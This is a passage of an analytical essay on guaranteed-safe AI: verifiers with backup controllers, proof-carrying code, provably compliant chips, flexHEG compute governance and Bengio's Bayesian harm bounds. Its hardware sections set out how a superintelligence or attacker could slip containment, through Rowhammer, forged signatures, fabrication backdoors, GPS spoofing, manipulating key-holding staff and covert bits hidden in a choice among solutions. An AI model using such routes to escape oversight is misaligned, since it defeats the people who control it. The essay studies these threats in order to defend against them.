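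Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller only brakes, and according to the world model, braking slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car can therefore stop within 40 metres. The advanced controller proposes continuing at the same speed for one more second, covering another 20 metres. If the obstacle is 65 metres away, the verifier allows this, because 45 metres will remain and the car needs 40. If the obstacle is 55 metres away, the verifier blocks it and the car brakes.

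Safety follows by induction. Braking would work at the start, and each action the verifier allows leaves the car where braking would still work, so the car can still stop when the verifier refuses an action. The verifier doesn't have to predict where the advanced controller will take the car or determine why. The advanced controller doesn't even have to be safe by itself, as long as the car stays in states from which the backup can recover.

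The proof still depends on the world model, but on much less of it. If ice lets the car slow by only 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 100 metres to stop and hits an obstacle that the verifier had classed as far enough away. The design also needs a backup that leads to a safe state, such as stopping a car at the roadside. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin, but the insulin already delivered goes on lowering the patient's blood sugar for hours, so the verifier must predict hours ahead to determine whether the next dose is recoverable.

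Ammann argues that the approach would lose little if trustworthy guarantees were possible only over short periods. She is right about the car, but how long a guarantee must last for the pump depends on how long insulin acts, and engineers can't shorten that by verifying more often.

The runtime monitor checks whether the model still fits, which matters because the guarantee is conditional on the model. One critic of GS AI likes the idea of monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee, which overlooks this condition. In the tank example, the model implies that the level has at most a 2^−7 (1 in 128) chance of ever reaching 7, so a monitor that hands over to a backup at 7 would rarely do so unnecessarily. It would also intervene before any overflow, since the level can't get from 6 to 10 without passing through 7.

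That works because the level changes by only 1 cm at a time. If a pipe bursts and the level jumps from 4 to 10 cm, the monitor detects the model's error, but the tank has already overflowed. Monitoring helps most with model errors that show up before they cause harm, and then only if the backup can handle the situation it takes over.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can produce strong guarantees about the physical world in the near future. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world is not such a system. Engineers used a formal verification tool to check software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have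 failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

Dickson makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Companies have strong reasons to want a proof that their cars won't crash, and the money to pay for one, but no car comes with such a proof. He regards the failure rates from models of bridges and buildings as estimates, not guarantees, so Ammann's comparison with bridges would not persuade him.

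His second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes.

His third objection is that even a perfect simulation would need data about the initial state of whatever it simulates. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, and people still had to proofread the resulting 1.4 petabytes of data for errors. Nobody will soon have such data for an entire person, let alone for everyone an AI might affect.

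In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

### Sound, but how loose?

Ammann replies that the model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can set a limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. An exact prediction would require complete data about the starting conditions, but a limit can hold for a range of them.

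This is a good answer to the argument from simulation. Dickson shows that nobody can predict precisely what happens in a body, but it may still be possible to put limits on it. The car's verifier can use a known minimum deceleration for the brakes instead of the exact friction between the tyres and the road. The tank's starting level can also be uncertain. If it is anywhere up to 3 cm, the bound on the probability of an overflow is B(3), or about 0.008, and if it is anywhere up to 6 cm, the bound is about 0.06. Each extra centimetre of uncertainty doubles the bound, so poor measurements weaken the guarantee but don't make it impossible.

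However, the bound can worsen much faster than that as the model becomes more cautious. Suppose the level really rises with probability 0.30, but engineers aren't sure and let the model include higher probabilities. The table gives the best possible bound for each choice.

| Highest probability of a rise that the model allows | Certified chance of ever overflowing |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 1/3 | 0.001 |
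| 0.40 | 0.017 |
| 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 1 |

All five models are sound, since each includes the true value. The last one is useless, because it shows only that the chance of failure is at most 1, which is true of every system. If the operators accept a risk of 1 in 100, the engineers can allow values up to about 0.387.

The engineers also have to justify whichever limit they choose. If they watch the tank for nearly 2,000 minutes and the water level rises in 30% of them, they can be about 99.9% confident that the probability of a rise is no higher than 1/3. But that assumes the probability stays the same, and past data can't rule out that it will be higher next week because somebody opens another valve upstream. A physical limit is more reliable, such as an inlet pipe too narrow to let in more water than the drain can remove. Ammann's reply is therefore stronger for systems where engineers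 can build in the limits than for those where they have to estimate them from observations.

Her example of a simplified model comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. Its developers trained it in a simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. They represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, this model has no certified limit on its error. The robot can misjudge a few balls in every match and still play well, so its success is evidence that a simple model can be accurate enough to be useful, but not that the model is sound.

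A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post had already pointed out that much of the work is in getting the tightness right. The model's set of possible worlds has to be large enough to include one in which a hostile AI's plan visibly does harm, so that the plan fails verification. But if the set includes every physically conceivable disaster, such as all the air molecules happening to move the wrong way, no plan passes. The commenter argued that if a suitable set exists for the real world, there should also be a much smaller example that shows the method working. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed that this should be possible and intended to demonstrate it. The tank isn't such an example, because its certificate covers chance and ignorance but not an AI that looks for gaps in the model.

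Dalrymple hopes that the leading AI developers would agree to use their most powerful systems only inside workflows with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they have reason to agree if the arrangement needs to last less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. If the bounds were so loose that the gatekeeper rejected nearly every controller, including useful ones, developers would lose that incentive, even if every bound were correct.

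Dalrymple and colleagues have another argument for optimism about world models. The AI systems that worry people most are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But a plan and a guarantee require different kinds of knowledge. A burglar needs to know only one way into a building, whereas someone guaranteeing its security has to know all of them. An AI's knowledge could also be in a form that experts can't audit.

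Their other answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over a system whose assumptions are hidden in its training data, because an expert can dispute a particular line in the model. A world model also partly answers Hatfield-Dodds. Working out directly what could go wrong produces a list of dangers, and a world model lets a verifier check a controller against every combination of those dangers, though it can't add any that nobody has thought of.

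### Grids and supply chains, but not chatbots

Ammann considers the approach a good fit for fields that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics. Her examples are managing or controlling electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. She considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. She also considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers.

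Whether people's behaviour averages out can make a large difference even on a grid. If a million homes each have a 5% chance of running a 3-kilowatt kettle at a given moment, they need 150 megawatts on average. If the homes act independently, the chance that they need more than about 153 megawatts is only one in a million. But they don't act independently at half-time in a football final. A model that makes no assumption about when people boil water has to allow for all the kettles at once, which is 3,000 megawatts. A useful model needs an assumption in between, such as a list of events that make people act together and a limit on how strongly each one does so. Grid operators can estimate this from their records, so Ammann's claim is plausible here, though the guarantee would cover only the kinds of events in the model.

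Supply chains are harder because a few companies can matter a lot, and their decisions don't average out. If the model allows any port to close at any time, it must also allow all of them to close at once, and then no controller can guarantee that hospitals receive their medicines. The verifier could still prove that deliveries continue as long as no more than one port closes. A planner can use that result if the condition is always stated with it.

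Dalrymple's thesis gives four criteria for a first application. The science should already be known in principle, small differences in starting conditions shouldn't dominate the outcome, the main difficulty should be the number of interacting parts, and there should be an existing controller to compare with the new one. The grid fits these criteria well. Some other fields on his list of possibilities fit less well, because detailed weather forecasts are very sensitive to starting conditions and planning long-term research means predicting what nobody knows yet.

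A second call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (June 2025), planned to narrow the application projects to between two and four fields in July 2026 and to have products or pilot deployments by the end of 2027. These would have been the first real test of the complete workflow. But ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part, which had a budget of £18 million and was supposed to train the controllers and find the certificates. It has also changed the scope of the application part. The programme is therefore no longer set to test the original design from beginning to end.

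One critic's complaint about the whole argument for GS AI bears directly on this choice of fields. Advocates talk about closed, well-understood systems when they explain why guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they explain why guarantees are necessary. The critic admits that these are often different advocates but still finds it frustrating.

Ammann answers that the same workflow could produce many narrow applications, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. But this makes the world model harder to build, because it must also account for attackers. A grid controller verified against storms and equipment failures has no guarantee against an attacker who falsifies sensor readings, unless the model allows for false readings. If the model allows every reading to be false, no controller that relies on them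 can be verified. The engineers would have to assume a limit on how many sensors an attacker can tamper with, and then find a way to enforce it.

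## Can hardware that runs only proven code hold a superintelligence?

A proof about a grid controller is worthless if an attacker can replace the controller with another program. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware programme would prevent this with chips that run only programs with a proof. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula had already developed proof-carrying code, in which a computer checks the proof supplied with an untrusted program before running the program.

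*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for users to add small programs to an operating system's kernel, where a faulty or malicious program can damage everything else on the machine. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. A user writes a program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the program and the proof together. The kernel checks the proof and runs the program only if the check succeeds. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program, and the kernel doesn't have to supervise the program as it runs. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* adds that the receiver needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority.

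### Seven instructions and a proof

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry consists of two words of memory, a tag and a data word. Suppose a user's tag is at address 1000 and the data word at 1008, so the next user's entry begins at 1016. The kernel starts the user's program with 1000 in register r0. The policy allows the program to read both words and to write to the data word if the tag isn't zero. It allows no other access to memory.

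The program adds 1 to the data if it has permission to do so:

1. Put r0 + 8 into r1.
2. Load the word at address r0 + 8 (the data) into r0.
3. Load the word at address r1 − 8 (the tag) into r2.
4. Add 1 to r0.
5. If r2 is zero, go to step 7.
6. Store r0 at address r1.
7. Stop.

The kernel works backwards from the last step to determine what needs proving. Step 6 is safe if the program may write to address r1, and because of the test in step 5, this matters only if the tag isn't zero. Steps 2 and 3 are safe if the program may read addresses r0 + 8 and r1 − 8. Since step 1 sets r1 to r0 + 8, the kernel can state these conditions in terms of r0's initial value. The program must be allowed to read r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8. If the word at r0 + 8 − 8 isn't zero, the program must also be allowed to write to r0 + 8.

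The policy grants exactly these permissions if r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Because a 64-bit register goes back to zero after 2^64 − 1, proving this equality also requires that r0 start with a valid register value. The policy guarantees this too, so the proof holds for every address the kernel might supply and any memory contents.

Suppose an attacker changes step 6 so that the program writes to r1 + 8, which is 1016, the address of the next user's tag. The kernel again works out what needs proving, and now the proof must show that the policy allows the program to write to r0 + 16. The policy doesn't, so the old proof no longer fits and no new one exists. The attacker can't prove something easier instead, because the kernel determines what must be proved from the program itself.

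A checker of about five pages of code checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds. Necula and Lee also wrote four programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The kernel checked each one once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then ran about ten times as fast as the usual kind, which an interpreter checks at every step. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, and sometimes a person had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

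### Chips that check before they run

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want all powerful chips to run only proven code, as Necula's kernel does, but with far more ambitious policies. They hope AI will soon write programs with proofs of complicated properties, for example that an AI system never escapes the computers it is supposed to run on. They expect these programs to be mostly ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify.

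They define provably compliant hardware as hardware governed by a provable contract, which uses secure hardware to check that an action complies with a formal specification before the device carries it out. For example, a drone might take off only if it has a signed permit and a proof that its route avoids airports. The device should be physically unable to break its provable contract, whereas a person can break a legal contract and may then have to answer to a court. A provable meta-contract limits how people can change other contracts, for example by prescribing a voting procedure.

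The device must also withstand people who open it. It contains secret cryptographic keys, which it needs to decrypt its memory and identify itself to other devices. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the keys, a process called zeroisation, so that someone who steals the device can't use it to do either.

Contracts can also limit when and where an AI runs. A chip with a clock could refuse to run a program after its expiry date, and a chip with a GPS receiver could refuse to run outside a given country. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest chips that need a "crypto drip", a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut down an AI by withholding them. They credit this idea to Anthony Aguirre.

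*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a detailed design for something similar. Thousands of small circuits throughout the chip would each enable an essential piece of the chip's logic only after recent authorisation. Each circuit would generate a number it uses only once, and the authoriser would return a licence valid only for that number, so a thief couldn't reuse an old licence. To run the chip without a licence, the thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic they control.

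The most ambitious part of the plan is to extend the proofs down to physics. A proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. A proof about the processor can establish this if its logic gates work, and a proof about the gates can establish that they work if voltages and temperatures stay within certain ranges. Each proof removes an assumption from the trusted base of the proof above it. If each of five layers has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the whole stack has at most a five-in-a-million chance of failing.

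The calculation is valid only if the description of each layer includes every way that layer can affect the one above. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that any physical system can be approximated as a computation. They acknowledge that turning the errors of this approximation into practical limits on a device's behaviour is a key challenge, and list it among the problems they invite others to solve.

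### Why greater intelligence would not help

Most defences assume that the attacker's abilities are limited. A password, for example, is safe only from people who can't guess it in time. Tegmark and Omohundro want a defence that works however capable the AI is. Their argument needs five premises, which have very different kinds of support.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No intelligence can prove a false statement in a sound system. | Mathematics |
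| Checking a proof is cheap and reliable. | Mathematics, and a small program with the chip it runs on |
| The hardware runs nothing without a valid proof. | Engineering and physics |
| The specification excludes the harms that matter. | People's ability to write down what they want |
| All the relevant hardware is covered. | Worldwide adoption |

If all five claims are true, no AI can use the covered hardware to cause the harms that the specification excludes. Mathematics alone guarantees only the claim about false statements, and even that requires a sound proof system, meaning one in which every provable statement is true.

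A single careless axiom can make a system unsound. For example, x + 1 is greater than x for all whole numbers, but not for 64-bit registers, where adding 1 to the largest value gives 0. If a kernel designer accepted the inequality as an axiom about registers, the system would contain a contradiction. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that a program may write to its neighbour's tag. The axioms are therefore part of the trusted base. But a system can have few axioms, and experts can examine them for years, so this premise is probably the safest of the five.

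A superintelligence could also find a fast way to forge digital signatures, which many provable contracts would check. Nobody has proved that the signatures in common use are hard to forge. Cryptographers assume they are because nobody has publicly found a fast method. An AI that found one could sign its own permits without proving anything false. The defence against such an AI therefore depends on an unproven assumption wherever it relies on ordinary cryptography.

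The premise about checking is also well supported, because checking time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a computer can keep a record of the programs it has already checked. Such a record doesn't help a drone that needs a new proof for every manoeuvre and can't always wait safely in mid-air for the checker to finish.

### Memory that changes without a write

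Necula and Lee proved their programs safe on an abstract machine, a simplified description of the processor. They left out the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts because a complete description would have been extremely complex and probably hard to trust. In the abstract machine, the contents of a memory address change only when a program writes to it.

In real memory chips, the data at an address can change without any instruction writing to it. The chips store bits as small electrical charges, and accessing one row of cells many times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Security researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to alter memory that their programs had no permission to change. A program could change the neighbour's tag at 1016 this way while carrying a valid proof that it never writes outside its own entry.

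Once engineers know about an effect like Rowhammer, they can include it in the model and, for example, have the hardware limit how often a program can access the same row of memory. The proof then covers Rowhammer, but not effects nobody has thought of yet. An AI that can't prove falsehoods may still be very good at finding those effects.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more radical worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is possible, but Rowhammer resulted from known physics that the model left out, and that seems the more likely way for a verified chip to fail.

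Somebody can also add a flaw on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a rare instruction charges a capacitor hidden in the chip, which eventually opens a backdoor. The design that engineers verified may be flawless, but the factory made a different chip. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that vulnerabilities introduced before fabrication can remain undetected until the chip is in use, and a Darmstadt thesis, *Flexible Hardware-based Security-aware Mechanisms and Architectures*, points out that nobody can patch hardware after fabrication the way they can patch software.

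Tegmark and Omohundro propose protected factories and chips designed for easy inspection. But the machines in the first protected factory would need controller chips made in an unprotected one. Inspection would have to establish that at least a small number of those chips could be trusted.

### Which attacker does the proof cover?

Omohundro disagrees with critics who consider reality too complicated for proofs. He argues that engineers in every field already simplify the world enough to design for it, and that chip designers follow rules that strongly guarantee how their chips will behave. He considers proofs about the software sufficient if an adversary can attack only through a device's intended digital channels. For physical attacks, he calls for a model of the device and a proof that it is secure against a stated class of adversaries, stronger than those engineers usually consider today.

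Such a proof might look like this, with invented numbers. A mesh of wires 0.2 mm apart surrounds a chip, and the key is 5 mm below the mesh. Breaking any wire triggers a mechanism that erases the key in a millisecond. A drill wider than 0.2 mm must break a wire, and it would then have to advance at 5 metres per second to reach the key before it is erased. If every drill in the stated class is wider than 0.2 mm and slower than 5 metres per second, the key is safe from all of them, however clever the attacker is.

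The proof doesn't cover an attacker who uses a thinner probe, or one who infers the key from the chip's electromagnetic radiation without opening anything. It is still worth having, because engineers can tell which attacks it covers and which remain. But an intelligent attacker will look for an attack it doesn't cover, so the defence is no longer unconditional in the original sense.

Tegmark and Omohundro call for both versions. They want hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack", but also proof that the device would detect every physically possible attack. A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor noticed a similar tension. Tegmark and Omohundro claim mathematical certainty, yet they hope only to make sensors more reliable. The reviewer considered this relatively minor, which seems too generous because erasing the key depends on those sensors.

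Sensors can also be too sensitive. If each chip erases its key by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips loses about 100 chips a year. An attacker who learns to trigger the sensors could disable far more, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this risk.

A geofence has the same weakness. One can prove that a chip stops whenever its GPS receiver reports a position abroad, but somebody can broadcast false GPS signals. A more robust method is to time the chip's replies. A trusted landmark sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. If the answer arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away, because light travels about 600 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away, and the chip can't answer before the question arrives. *Hardware-Level Governance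 of AI Compute* (2026) rates software versions of such delay methods as feasible in the near term. They work only while the key stays inside the chip, since a thief who extracts it can use a computer next to the landmark to answer for a chip on another continent.

Dalrymple is more cautious about hardware than about software. In a talk on secure chips, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), he said that a sufficiently capable defender "just wins" in software. As evidence, he cited HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that ran from 2013 to 2017 and, by his account, showed that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He considered it "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks.

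He still thinks it should be possible, because anything that enters or leaves a volume has to cross its surface. Engineers could try to list every way across, put sensors on some and mask others with noise. This is much easier to model than a human body, which gives the hardware programme an advantage over proofs about patients. But an AI chip needs power, cooling and data connections, which all cross the surface too.

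### An employee with valid credentials

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Suppose somebody builds it with verified software and a perfect enclosure, and an AI elsewhere persuades an employee to hand over her password and then logs in. The computer has still met its specification, because the AI's credentials were valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro want provable contracts around nuclear weapons partly because AI systems may persuade, bribe or blackmail people. The contracts would prevent any small group from launching a weapon by breaking the rules, but people still have to be able to change the rules. A meta-contract for making those changes can require a two-thirds vote and verify every signature, but it can't establish that nobody manipulated the voters. A critic of GS AI asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human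 psychology, and nobody has an answer that would support a proof.

Restricting what the AI can communicate is more promising. Omohundro wants powerful AI systems to receive formal problems and return only solutions with proofs, which a gatekeeper checks. This leaves much less room for persuasion than a conversation does. If a problem has several correct solutions, the AI can still send information through its choice among them, and 1,024 solutions would let it send 10 bits. If the AI must also prove that no other solution exists, as in ARIA's call for proposals, it has no choice of solution, and the gatekeeper can discard the proof after checking it. However, people can use such an AI only for problems they can state formally.

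Even if nobody is manipulated, the specification may be wrong. Bayesian Investor expects people to demand either more safety than they need, so that a missing proof doesn't indicate danger, or too little, so that a valid proof doesn't indicate safety. In response to the worry that concepts such as harm are vague, Tegmark and Omohundro say that proofs of simpler properties, especially in cybersecurity, would already be very valuable. That is a good reason to start with simple properties, but proving them doesn't exclude all the harms in the argument for an unconditional defence.

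Requiring hardware to run only proven code also makes it hard to build a new AI. As Bayesian Investor points out, training a neural network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. Developers might instead prove that no information leaves the training computer except through the process that checks the result. This requirement is easier to specify because it resembles Necula's memory policy more than a theory of harm. But developers could not experiment with a network to find out why its proof failed, and any physical leak from the computer would defeat the purpose.

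### The computers nobody covered

Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only programs that come with a proof of compliance. They would first protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI, along with the factories and supply chains that produce those chips. Until all the old chips are gone, anyone who has enough of them can run an AI without a proof.

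This problem is more serious if a dangerous AI needs little computing power. Omohundro says it would be simpler if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate. But judging from recent small models, he thinks even an AI on a phone may become capable of harm. Nobody is likely to replace every phone with provably compliant hardware soon.

His answer is to protect the infrastructure that an AI would have to use or attack. An AI on an unprotected phone still couldn't launch a missile if the missile's controls required a valid proof. Only machines that can do serious damage would then need protection, which may be fewer than all computers. Multi-step attacks also become harder, because an attack that needs five machines fails if any one of them blocks it. However, an attack that needs only one machine succeeds if that machine is unprotected, and hospitals,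 waterworks and banks use a great many machines.

States must also want to take part. Bayesian Investor put the chance that the strategy would significantly reduce AI risk at about 50% if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that would happen. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) uses a simple game-theoretic model of states deciding whether to break a related agreement on AI. In the model, the agreement is stable if a state that breaks it has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning isn't much more than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power.

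A simple calculation roughly reproduces these figures. If the agreement is worth 1 and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state is almost indifferent. If the state believes the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, the value rises to about 1.11, which favors breaking the agreement. Adoption therefore depends on how risky states believe AI is, which a proof about a chip cannot establish.

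### Verifying facts about chip use instead

Petrie and colleagues examine flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it. The AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor", and everything going to and from the AI chip would have to pass through that processor. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets and could also destroy the chip.

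FlexHEG chips can run a program without a proof that it is safe. Their main purpose is to let owners make verifiable claims about how they have used the chips. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to training a model. Their guarantee processors sign receipts for these amounts, add them up, and release only the statement that training used fewer than 10^25 operations. A foreign government can check the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

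Receipts can also rule out secret training runs above a certain size. If 1,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they can perform about 2.59 × 10^24 in 30 days. If receipts account for 2.50 × 10^24 of those operations, a secret training run on these chips can have used at most about 9 × 10^22. The inspector needs to know how fast the chips are and that their keys are still secret, but doesn't need a definition of harm.

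The guarantee processor could optionally enforce rules, such as blocking large training runs that lack a licence. This is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Dalrymple originally envisioned tamper-proof devices, free of software bugs, that would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, without any authority needing to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

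One of their reasons is that a chip can't observe intent. If an AI looks for weaknesses in a computer system, the computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They also consider it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in the devices before they are widely used, so they expect occasional physical inspections to be necessary. Inspectors have to know who owns the devices and where they are, which sacrifices the privacy that was part of the original vision. These objections are even stronger for provably compliant hardware, which would have to enforce more complicated rules against a stronger adversary.

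FlexHEG also depends on fewer things going right than a chip meant to contain a superintelligence. A flaw in a system that only verifies claims weakens confidence in those claims, but inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may still discover a violation. If a superintelligence finds a flaw in the chip containing it, people may not get another chance to contain it. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG would probably govern only the AI systems that need the most computing power, and that some people will always have chips without it.

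FlexHEG devices were still at the design stage in 2025, when *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called them "conceptual". IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposed a three-year research programme, at about $30 million, to build a prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic environment. Under the proposal, industry would then develop it further.

Evidence from 2026 doesn't show much progress towards tamper-proof devices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms had low technological readiness and no working prototypes. It also warns that a single guarantee processor, though easier to protect, creates a single point of failure. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems, makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they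 design against.

Location checks have advanced further, mainly because the US Congress wants to stop chip smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

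In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Nvidia had just announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location. The act may require less than that. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the March version as letting the Commerce Department accept periodic on-site audits instead of electronic tracking, and points out that owners could move smuggled chips before an announced visit.

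## Is a Bayesian estimate of harm a guarantee?

Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would run only programs that come with a proof. Yoshua Bengio's essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) instead describes a gatekeeper that would block any action too likely to cause harm, estimating that likelihood from many competing theories of the world. Bengio worries most about an AI that is confidently wrong about a danger because its training settled on one explanation of the data when others fitted equally well.

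More data of the same kind may not show which theory is correct. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain drug have low blood sugar. The drug may lower blood sugar, or doctors may tend to prescribe it to people whose blood sugar is already low. Both theories can fit a million records equally well, but they predict different results when a doctor gives the drug to a new patient. Ordinary training doesn't reward a neural network for keeping track of both.

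Bengio's AI would start with a prior, which gives every theory a weight before any data arrive and favours theories with short descriptions. Theories that predict the data well then gain weight and the others lose it, and the new weights form the posterior. The AI would not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. An action that passes this test is safe as long as the true theory is among the plausible ones.

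### One dose, three theories

Somebody has to decide how much weight a theory needs to count as plausible. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an insulin pump is about to give a dose, and harm means the patient's blood sugar then falls dangerously low.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patient responds normally to insulin. | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
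| The patient is unusually sensitive to insulin. | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| The patient has a rare hormone deficiency. | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The weighted average is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.011. More than four-fifths of that comes from the hormone deficiency, although it is the least likely theory. If the pump instead uses the worst theory with a weight above 0.05, the figure is 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.005, the deficiency is also included and the figure rises to 0.9.

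Suppose the pump may give a dose only if the figure is below 0.03. It gives this dose if it uses the average or the cutoff of 0.05, but withholds it if it uses the cutoff of 0.005. Now imagine 1,000 patients with the same records, and assume the weights are accurate, so 10 of them have the deficiency. If all 1,000 get the dose, it harms about 11 patients, 9 of them because of the deficiency. The cutoff of 0.005 protects these 11 but also denies the dose to about 989 patients it would not have harmed, and people with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

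Better data can make the choice easier. Suppose a blood test is positive for 95% of people with the deficiency and 5% of people without it. After a negative result, the weight of the deficiency falls from 0.01 to about 0.0005. That is below both cutoffs, so even the stricter rule now gives 0.02 and the pump can deliver the dose.

### When the worst plausible theory is a real bound

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, proved theorems that turn this kind of rule into a guarantee. The theorems rest on three assumptions:

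- The possible theories form a list, which may be infinite, and the true theory is on it with a prior weight above zero.
- Harm is a yes-or-no event, and every theory gives it a probability in every situation.
- The posterior is exact.

The simpler theorem is for independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same unchanging distribution. It also requires that no two theories describe the same distribution. For each theory, one multiplies the posterior weight by the probability of harm, and then picks the theory with the largest product. Once there are enough data,

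P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D),

where x is the situation and the proposed action, D is the data, τ* is the true theory and τ̃ is the theory with the largest product.

In the proof, the true theory ends up with more weight than any other, given enough independent data. Another theory can then have a larger product of weight and probability of harm only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

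In the pump example, the products are 0.00009, 0.0018 and 0.009, so the rule selects the deficiency and gives 0.9. If the deficiency had a weight of only 0.001, its product would be 0.0009, so the rule would select unusual sensitivity and give 0.02. If the patient did have the deficiency, this supposed bound would be 45 times too low. The theorem doesn't exclude that error, because it holds only after some number of observations, N, and gives no way to calculate N. Bengio and colleagues note that further assumptions about the theories would yield a rate of convergence.

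A pump's data aren't independent anyway, since each dose affects later readings. For dependent data, the bound uses a set of theories chosen by posterior weight. A theory is in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. While the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives is an upper bound on the true probability. This guarantee applies from the first observation, not only after an unknown N.

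The proof resembles the certificate for the water tank. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Like the tank's function B, W never grows on average, so it is unlikely ever to rise far above its starting value. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is therefore at most δ.

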